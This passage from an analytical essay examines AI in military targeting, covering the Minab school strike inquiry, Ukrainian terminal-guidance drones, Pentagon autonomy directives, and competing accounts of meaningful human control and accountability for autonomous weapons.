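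The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a software tool not linked to the official target database. The note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. American doctrine also offers an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

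Investigators considered whether AI or other data software had caused the mistake. Officials told the Times that this was unlikely and that the cause was probably human error. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts. Reviewers looking only at a recent picture would have had little reason to doubt the label. Comparing it with older pictures would have shown them that walls and a separate entrance had appeared. A second reviewer would probably have missed the mistake too, if both relied on the same database. Yet the school had its own website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

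In July, CNN reported evidence that haste had played a part. Three sources described repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) reports that two of them said senior commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists significantly. If the official report confirms this, haste contributed to the deaths. But the commanders would have skipped a check on old human intelligence, which is a different failure from an operator approving a machine's suggestion too quickly. For now the evidence for outdated data is strong, the evidence for haste rests on anonymous sources, and no published evidence shows that AI caused the strike.

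None of this excuses the attackers. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that their use of outdated intelligence showed that they had failed to take all feasible precautions.

Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official attributed the delay that followed to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In late June, President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." Democratic senators demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before November 3.

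### Ukrainian drones that lose their pilots

In Ukraine, software has taken over a different part of the attack, the last few seconds. The pilot steers a small attack drone using video from its camera, but the radio link often fails close to the target, where jamming is strong and hills or buildings block the signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. The software then follows that part of the picture and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the link fails.

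By the time the link fails, the pilot has chosen the vehicle, judged it to be military and accepted the risk to anything nearby. The software chooses only the flight path. A drone that locks on from 300 metres away and flies at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to arrive. In that time, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a family car pulls up beside the target, and the software might switch to a similar vehicle. These risks are small compared with those of a drone that looks for its own target after losing its link, as Russia's V2U reportedly can. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a drone that attacks only the vehicle its pilot marked is semi-autonomous.

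Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that the operator always commands the strike, to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter said the same. These companies are describing their own products, but they also have a practical reason to keep the operator. Matviyuk said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. That reason will weaken as the software improves, and his company wants to use "the human element less and less" in the operator's job.

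Terminal guidance saves drones that would otherwise be lost and makes the pilot's job easier, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of pilots needed, since each drone may still need one for most of its flight. There are no reliable public figures on how often these drones hit something the pilot did not mark.

### A command for autonomous warfare

When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, he said the lesson from Ukraine was that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer will lead the command, which will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment and people that the Army or Navy has. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. The team's memo of November 30 sets December 31 as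 the date for consulting Congress on those powers. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it from that memo, includes building cheap drones and "winning the cost exchange" (roughly, making the enemy spend more than America does). It is also to lead the department "in autonomous warfare" and "deliver persistent combat power". The mission statement does not mention human judgment, civilians or the number of machines per operator.

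One sentence is limited evidence, since few mission statements list the rules an organisation must follow, and Directive 3000.09 still applies to every weapon the command uses. But the mission gives the commander a reason to spend less on people and no reason to spend more. Project Agincourt's guidance to the armed services and the new career fields for robotics will matter more, because they could set crew sizes and training. If the Pentagon wants to limit workload, they are the natural place to do it.

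### More care or more strikes

Defenders of systems like Maven argue that they let people think harder about each target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Suppose that, in an hour's work on one target, an analyst spent 58 minutes collecting and two minutes analysing, and that software cuts the collecting to six minutes. The analyst's commander can then use the saved time in several ways:

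| Use of the saved time | Targets per hour | Collecting, per target | Analysis, per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None saved (before the software) | 1 | 58 minutes | 2 minutes |
| All on closer analysis | 1 | 6 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Split between the two | 5 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| All on more targets | 7.5 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

If the commander splits the time, the analyst handles five times as many targets and still spends three times as long analysing each one. An army can therefore truthfully claim to be both faster and more careful, but it could still make more mistakes in total because it carries out more strikes.

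Software can also show people evidence they would otherwise miss, and Minab is a good argument for using it that way. It can compare old and new pictures of every building on a target list, which few staffs have time to do by hand. After the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. But it cannot correct the official database itself, so someone still has to act on its warnings.

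Ramos (2026) makes a similar case in *We Shot the Wrong People*. As a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised soldiers to fire when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have changed the outcome, but wants it to inform the person in charge and never make the decision.

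Critics doubt that commanders will spend the saved time on checking, and some of what armed forces have done supports that doubt. The US Army said it hoped for 1,000 decisions an hour, not for longer reviews. Oliverio reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that AI reduces the time available to intervene. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told Albergotti that forces might rely too much on machine outputs and cut short "critical human review".

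The Pentagon has also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026), and officials said those who remain may not investigate Minab. The Intercept (2026) had reported in May that the department's watchdog found it might not be complying with its policy on civilian harm. Maven did not cause these cuts, and current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented deaths in Iran. But a military that planned to use the time it saved to take more care would probably keep its specialists in civilian protection.

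Faster targeting does not always lead to more strikes. A military with a fixed list of sites to destroy may use better software to carry out the same number of strikes in one day instead of ten. Commanders could also fairly argue that a quick opening attack saves their own soldiers' lives. The objection to faster targeting is stronger when software keeps adding new names or buildings to the list, as Lavender reportedly did.

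### What the armed forces have not published

Armed forces that use these systems could settle much of the argument with records they may already hold. Four kinds would help most:

- how many targets each reviewer handled per shift, and how long each review took;
- how old the newest picture or report was when someone approved the strike;
- how many proposed targets reviewers rejected, and how often they were right to reject or approve;
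- how many civilians were harmed per strike, counted in the same way throughout.

To show how commanders used the time the software saved, the figures would have to cover similar targets before and after it was introduced. If commanders had used the time to review targets more carefully, reviews would have become longer and relied on more recent evidence. If they had used it for more strikes, each reviewer would have handled more targets, with no more time for each. The figures should also be separated by type of target, since lawyers may study a headquarters for hours while someone approves a list of trucks in seconds.

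Almost none of this is public. Israel has not released Lavender's records, and the Pentagon has not published review times or rejection rates for Iran. The public figures are mostly totals. In May, Cooper told the Senate that Minab was the only incident of civilian casualties Cooper knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, which would be a rate of about 0.007 percent. But investigations by human rights groups and news organisations contradicted that record, according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. With its team for assessing civilian casualties down from ten people to one, according to Politico, Central Command was likely to find few of its mistakes.

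## Do limits set in advance count as human control?

Limits set in advance can count as human control if they are narrow enough for the commander to foresee what the weapon will strike, and if little is likely to change before it does. A commander who sends drones against a particular tank column in open desert can reasonably claim to control that attack. A commander who releases the same drones over farmland for an hour, with orders to attack a common make of truck, has a much weaker claim. But an operator who approves each truck after a glance may not control much either, so the timing of the decision isn't enough to determine whether a human is in control.

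### Four versions of one search

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides to attack. Armies can save some of this labour by letting software propose targets for an operator to approve. They save more if the drones attack unless the operator objects. They save the most if a commander sets the targets, area and duration before launch and nobody has to watch. With each step, the human decision comes earlier and covers more.

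Suppose an army runs the farmland search in four ways, with the same drones and the same recognition software:

| Design | What a person decides | If nobody acts after launch | Category in the 2023 directive | Senior review for attack missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Approval | Whether to strike each proposed truck, with 20 seconds for each | The drones hold fire | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
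| B. Veto | Whether to object to each strike within 20 seconds | The drones strike | Operator-supervised autonomous | Needed |
| C. Area search | The type of truck, the area and a one-hour limit | The drones strike any truck that fits | Autonomous | Needed |
| D. Column attack | Which column of trucks to attack | The drones strike that column | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |

The 2023 directive, still the latest public version in early December 2026, classifies these designs by who selects the target. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". In the approval design, the software may find a truck and propose it, but the operator selects it by approving it. In the column attack, the operator selects a specific group before launch. In the area search, the commander names only a type of truck, which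 does not count as a specific group, so the drones select the targets. The drones also select the targets in the veto design, where the operator can only stop them.

The veto design needs senior review because the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons cover only defence, and hunting trucks is an attack. If the operator had too many drones to stop a bad strike in time, the design might not meet the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, but the weapon would still be autonomous and need the same review.

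Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous doesn't depend on how carefully its users make their decisions. An operator who approves 60 trucks as targets in 20 minutes, barely looking at what surrounds them, is using a semi-autonomous weapon. A commander who spends a day choosing an empty stretch of road and an hour when civilians are indoors is using an autonomous one, and only the autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials.

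The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive's testing rules cover both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The directive's rules on controls and training also cover both, so the approval and column designs are exempt only from the senior review.

Outsiders may be unable to tell which design an army used, because a drone that can work either way leaves the same wreckage in both modes. Just Security cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had found and attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded the drones had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the strikes. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that American forces have fielded an offensive weapon that works like the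 area search, though the Pentagon has never said that it has none.

The categories are harder to apply when software outside the drone chooses the target. Suppose a program at headquarters assigns a truck to each drone, and the drone flies there and strikes. The drone is not semi-autonomous, because the directive defines an operator as a person and no person selected the truck. Whether it is part of an autonomous weapon depends on whether the program counts as part of the weapon. CSIS would settle this by defining autonomous weapon systems to include any software that can select and engage targets through the weapons it commands. The program would then face the same review as the drones in the area search. CSIS wants the change partly so that American forces can adopt such software faster, but it would also be useful to people who want to slow that adoption.

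### What makes someone the person in control?

An operator can have a stop button but no realistic chance to use it. This weakens the answer many people would give, that whoever can stop a strike controls it. The approval and veto designs let the operator stop a strike, but the other two do so only while the radio link works and someone is watching. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports that critics think requiring an operator somewhere in the kill chain is too loose a standard, because operators have little time, see only part of the situation and tend to accept what the machine gives them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that the difficulty is greatest when people supervise systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond their own.

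*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises the view of the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. The approval design meets this standard. The veto design and the area search do not, because their operators never decide to start an individual attack. The column attack meets it if the strikes on the column count as a single attack and the flight is short, though "near-time" is not defined in minutes.

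Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers from Delft University of Technology, propose a different test. They draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, under which, roughly, people control what they do if they would have acted differently given a good enough reason. They derive two conditions for controlling a machine. "Tracking" requires the machine to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" requires that an investigator could always follow an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of doctors' views on decision-support software, quotes a stricter wording, in which the outcome must be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of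 someone who designs or interacts with the system.

Engineers usually judge control by how, and how much, a person operates a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, under the tracking condition, control depends more on whether the machine's behaviour varies with the person's reasons. A person can therefore control a machine without ever touching it, and approving its every action is not enough to guarantee control.

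We can apply this to the drones by changing one fact and asking whether the strike would still happen. Suppose the army truck went back to its owner this morning and is hauling grain. In the approval design, the strike stops if the grain shows in the picture and the operator notices it within 20 seconds. In the veto design, the operator must also press the button in time. In the area search, the strike goes ahead, because the type, place and hour still match. In the column attack, the truck is safe if it has left the column, but not if the farmer is stuck between two army trucks.

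Designers can make the area search respond to more reasons by adding conditions. If the commander would not want a strike while people stood beside the truck, the software could hold fire whenever it detected someone within 50 metres. The software might do better than a tired operator on facts like this, which a camera can often see, but it would probably do worse on facts that need interpretation, such as whether a truck parked at a farm is there to collect soldiers or crops.

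The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons the drones should follow. A commander in a hurry may care mostly about destroying trucks, and drones that served this aim perfectly would be dangerous. *Many roads lead to Rome* points out that anyone who applies the condition must first decide which people and which moral reasons count. For weapons, the law of war sets a minimum, since a commander's wish to ignore civilians cannot count as a relevant moral reason.

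Tracing is hardest to meet in the area search. An engineer may know that the software confuses two makes of truck in the rain, and the commander may know that farmers use the road at dawn. If nobody knows both facts, nobody can foresee what the drones will do on a wet morning, even though the engineer and the commander have each done their jobs well.

Roorda argues that sound targeting procedures are enough, which treats control as shared among designers, testers, planners and commanders. All four designs could pass this test. Its advantage is that it describes how armies work, since even the operator who approves each truck sees only what other people chose to put on the screen. Its weakness is that each person may assume somebody else has made the crucial check. At Minab, where American forces hit a school in February 2026, several people had reviewed the building but nobody had corrected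 the database that labelled it military. Shared control can also lapse when the software changes. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army website, proposes a rule for when targeting software should go back for legal review after an update, retraining or a change of model. Such a rule matters most for the area search, where no operator looks at the truck afterwards.

| Design | Someone decides to start each attack | Someone can intervene | Tracking and tracing | Shared control |
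|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Approval | Yes | Yes | If the operator can take in the relevant facts within 20 seconds | If the earlier checks were sound |
| B. Veto | No | If the operator is watching and the link works | As for approval, but a missed request becomes a strike | If the earlier checks were sound |
| C. Area search | No | Rarely | For the facts that the limits cover, if someone understands both the software and the place | If tests and planning covered this area and hour |
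| D. Column attack | Yes, if the column counts as one target | Perhaps not after launch | While the column stays together and away from civilians | If the operator's information was good and recent |

The accounts differ most on the approval design and the area search. O'Connell and Asaro would prefer approval every time. By the tracking condition, a strictly limited search over an empty military road could be under better control than 60 rushed approvals over a busy one. The tracking condition seems the better guide to whether a strike would have been called off if there had been a good reason to. But O'Connell and Asaro's rule is much easier to check, because a log can show whether someone approved each strike but not whether the drones would have held fire if the facts had been different.

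### When the column scatters

An attack on a tank column can turn into an area search while the drones are in flight. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. According to Just Security, this would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. The article also leaves open whether the commander who approved that order could bear responsibility if the swarm then broke the law.

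Much depends on whether the drones have kept track of the tanks the operator selected. If a surveillance drone has followed each tank since the operator selected the formation, the selection still identifies them. If the swarm only looks for tanks of the right model in roughly the right place, it is carrying out an area search that no senior official has approved. Engineers could prevent this by making the drones abandon any target they lose sight of, and by making the operator's selection expire after a few minutes unless renewed. Under jamming, these rules would prevent some strikes.

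The danger also depends on the kind of target. If a swarm loses track of an enemy tank and finds another tank, the second is probably a legitimate target too, unless its crew is surrendering. The risk is greater with an army truck on a farm road, because the next truck the swarm finds may belong to a farmer.

### The case for deciding beforehand

Armies have long let weapons find their targets after launch. Some homing missiles lock on only in flight, and the Pentagon's directive still counts them as semi-autonomous. In the early 1990s Israel had the Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars by itself. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Mines attack whatever sets them off, and nobody chooses when.

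Some of these weapons are better precedents for the area search than others. A homing missile briefly searches a small patch for a target that a person has already picked, so it is a precedent for the column attack. The Harpy is closer to the area search, but a military radar's signal is far better evidence of what the target is than a truck's shape is. Mines are the closest match, since nobody knows in advance who will set one off, but most states have renounced mines meant to be set off by people, largely because they go on killing civilians for years after a war. Drones that stop after an hour would avoid that particular harm. The directive doesn't apply to mines, so an official who cites them as a precedent cannot claim that they passed the same tests.

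A better argument is that people often decide well when they have time. Planners can study traffic, consult a lawyer and ask a colleague to look for mistakes, none of which can be done in 20 seconds. Suppose the software flags 60 trucks in an hour and six of them belong to farmers. If the operator in the approval design catches half of the mistakes, the drones hit three farmers' trucks. In a badly planned area search, they hit all six. But if planners learn that farmers stay off the road after curfew and choose an hour when only two of the 60 flagged trucks would be civilian, the area search hits only those two.

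In this example, planning removes two-thirds of the errors and the operator's approval removes half. Advance limits are safer than approval whenever they remove a larger share of the mistakes than the operator would have caught. Jamming also cannot interrupt a decision already made. However, an army could use the planners' hour and keep the operator too. If the operator still caught half of the remaining mistakes, the drones would hit only one civilian truck. So the example supports careful planning in every design, but it justifies removing the operator only if the army has no operator to spare or the link will fail.

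Setting limits in advance also does not guarantee careful planning. A commander can draw a box on a map as quickly as an operator can press a button, and the commander's decision may affect many more trucks.

### What can change after launch

A judgment about a target gets less reliable as it ages. Suppose civilians come close to a parked army truck at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that someone has arrived within t hours of the last human look is

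1 − e^(−t/2)

The chance is about 0.3 percent after 20 seconds, 8 percent after a ten-minute flight, 15 percent after 20 minutes (the delay in the tank example), and 39 percent after an hour. An operator who sent drones against parked trucks using hour-old pictures would run a large risk of harming people nearby. In the area search, nobody looked at the truck beforehand, so the commander has to plan for the share of trucks that have people around them at any given moment.

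Military advantage, the other side of the proportionality judgment, can also change during an attack. Destroying the first ten ammunition trucks might stop an enemy offensive. If the offensive collapses after 20 minutes, destroying the next ten may gain very little, but the drones in the area search will keep attacking because their limits don't refer to the offensive. An operator who approves each attack could stop if told that the offensive had collapsed.

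A commander can reduce this problem by setting limits so strict that almost any strike within them would be proportionate. The drones might attack only moving trucks on a road closed to civilians, with no other vehicle or person in sight. If the expected harm to civilians is close to zero, it matters less that the advantage of each strike is uncertain. This is the best answer supporters of advance limits have to the proportionality objection, and it fits the Red Cross's view that every strike a weapon might make must be lawful. But such strict limits rule out many targets, and they rely on software to detect people who may be behind a wall or under a tarpaulin.

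Ramos, the former Ranger whose platoon fired on the wrong place in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little they could mistake for a target. In close combat on the ground, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers infer which from behaviour and context. Ramos thinks more data and computing power will not give machines this judgment. That prediction is uncertain, since software keeps improving and people misread such scenes too, as Ramos's own case shows. His distinction between surroundings is more reliable, because limits on area and time are more useful where few civilians could come within them. Farmland with a few roads falls between the open ocean and a city street, and may be closer to the street at harvest time, when more people are in the fields.

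Limits can also be widened over time. A commander might begin with a square five kilometres on each side for one hour, then double each side and allow three hours after a successful night. The drones would then cover four times the area for three times as long. If traffic is evenly spread, they would encounter about 12 times as many trucks, though the commander would still make only one decision. Adding a second type of truck would widen the order again, and each extension would look modest compared with the last.

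The directive does little to stop this. It requires a weapon to stay within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, but that doesn't limit how long a time or how large an area the commander can choose. A commander who wants the drones to search a whole province for a day can set limits that allow it. The Geneva measures call for "appropriate" limits but don't give a maximum either.

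An army could make its limits harder to stretch by requiring the commander to write down how many strikes to expect. If the commander expected five in an hour, the drones would stop after five and wait for a new order. A sixth match might mean that the enemy had sent more trucks than expected, or that the software had started to mistake tractors for trucks. Either way, the commander would learn that the forecast was wrong. The drones would stop even if jamming kept them from reporting why.

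### Who answers for a bad strike?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures despite having little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water, and a relief valve then jammed open. The control room had no direct display of how much cooling water was left. Operators wrongly thought there was too much and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse,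 but managers had ignored repeated trouble with the same filters and cut corners on testing valves, and designers had left the operators to guess at the water level. Elish finds the same pattern in the case of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018, where the car's safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

The approval design could easily put its operator in this position. After a strike on a farmer, investigators will find a record that the operator approved it. They may pay less attention to whoever chose the 20-second limit, cropped the picture or assigned the operator 28 drones. In the veto design, the operator could take the blame for not stopping a strike, perhaps on a truck the operator never saw. In 2003, an officer's order to ready the launchers led a Patriot battery to shoot down an American F/A-18. The officer nearly took the blame when an Army board recommended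 a reprimand.

Advance limits could distribute blame more fairly. The commander who signs an order for an area search has time, staff and the authority to refuse, so it is reasonable to ask them why the order covered a road full of farmers. The column attack also leaves one clear decision to examine. But these designs can also leave nobody clearly responsible. The commander may say that the software misidentified the truck, and the software's developers may reply that nobody should have used it over farmland. Blaming one of them anyway would not solve the problem because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue, holding someone legally responsible may be unfair, and hard to enforce in court, if they lacked the knowledge, capacity or opportunity to prevent the harm.

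Ramos immediately told a superior that the order to fire had been Ramos's own decision and responsibility. Ramos could meaningfully take responsibility, having heard the reports from the snipers and the machine-gun team and chosen to act on them. An operator who saw only a picture and a confidence score would have less to take responsibility for.

Commanders can also be responsible for what others do. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Australia has joined and the United States has not, commanders must try to prevent violations by the people they command and act when violations occur. Superiors can bear responsibility if they had information that should have warned them of a violation and did not take feasible steps to stop it. This rule fits the case of a commander who knows that operators approve trucks without looking. It fits the area search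 less well, because a drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. Investigators would instead have to ask whether the commander's decision to launch was reasonable, given what the commander knew about the software and the area.

In the United States, the armed forces will mostly handle such questions internally. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses a June memorandum that places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The organisation that chose the design, crew size and limits would therefore also judge whether the operator or commander had used them properly.

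The article on The Cove describes the problem from a commander's point of view. At 2:47 in the morning, software from an allied country recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander did not build or review the software, cannot fully audit it and does not know whether the allied or the Australian standard applies. Australia's published doctrine does not yet cover this situation, so the commander improvises a procedure, and this time the strike goes well.

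The article offers five draft procedures and asks readers to choose which of them their unit would try out before its next exercise:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike.
- Staff flag a recommendation if the training data is of unknown origin, an ally supplied it or developers have recently updated the model. The flag does not stop the strike, but it requires better records and may prompt a review.
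- A second person with authority must agree if the expected civilian harm passes a threshold or the recommendation comes from an ally.
- The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the unit can verify the target independently of the AI and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
- After each strike based on an AI recommendation, the unit records the model, its confidence and the checks that people made, so that the wider force can learn from them.

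These procedures would partly protect the operator and commander from becoming a crumple zone, because the record would show what the software told them and how long they had. They would also take time. Five questions in 30 seconds allow six seconds for each question and its answer. If every truck in the approval design received the full 90 seconds, 60 trucks would take an hour and a half, so an hour's search would need two teams instead of one operator working for 20 minutes.

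The procedures suit the column attack better, because the staff can go through them once before launch. They hardly fit the area search. Before launch, the legal officer could ask whether the unit had independently verified the target, but there would be no particular truck to verify yet, and nobody would ask again once the drones had found one. The officer could still ask what else on those roads the software might identify as an army truck, and refuse to clear the search until someone had an answer.
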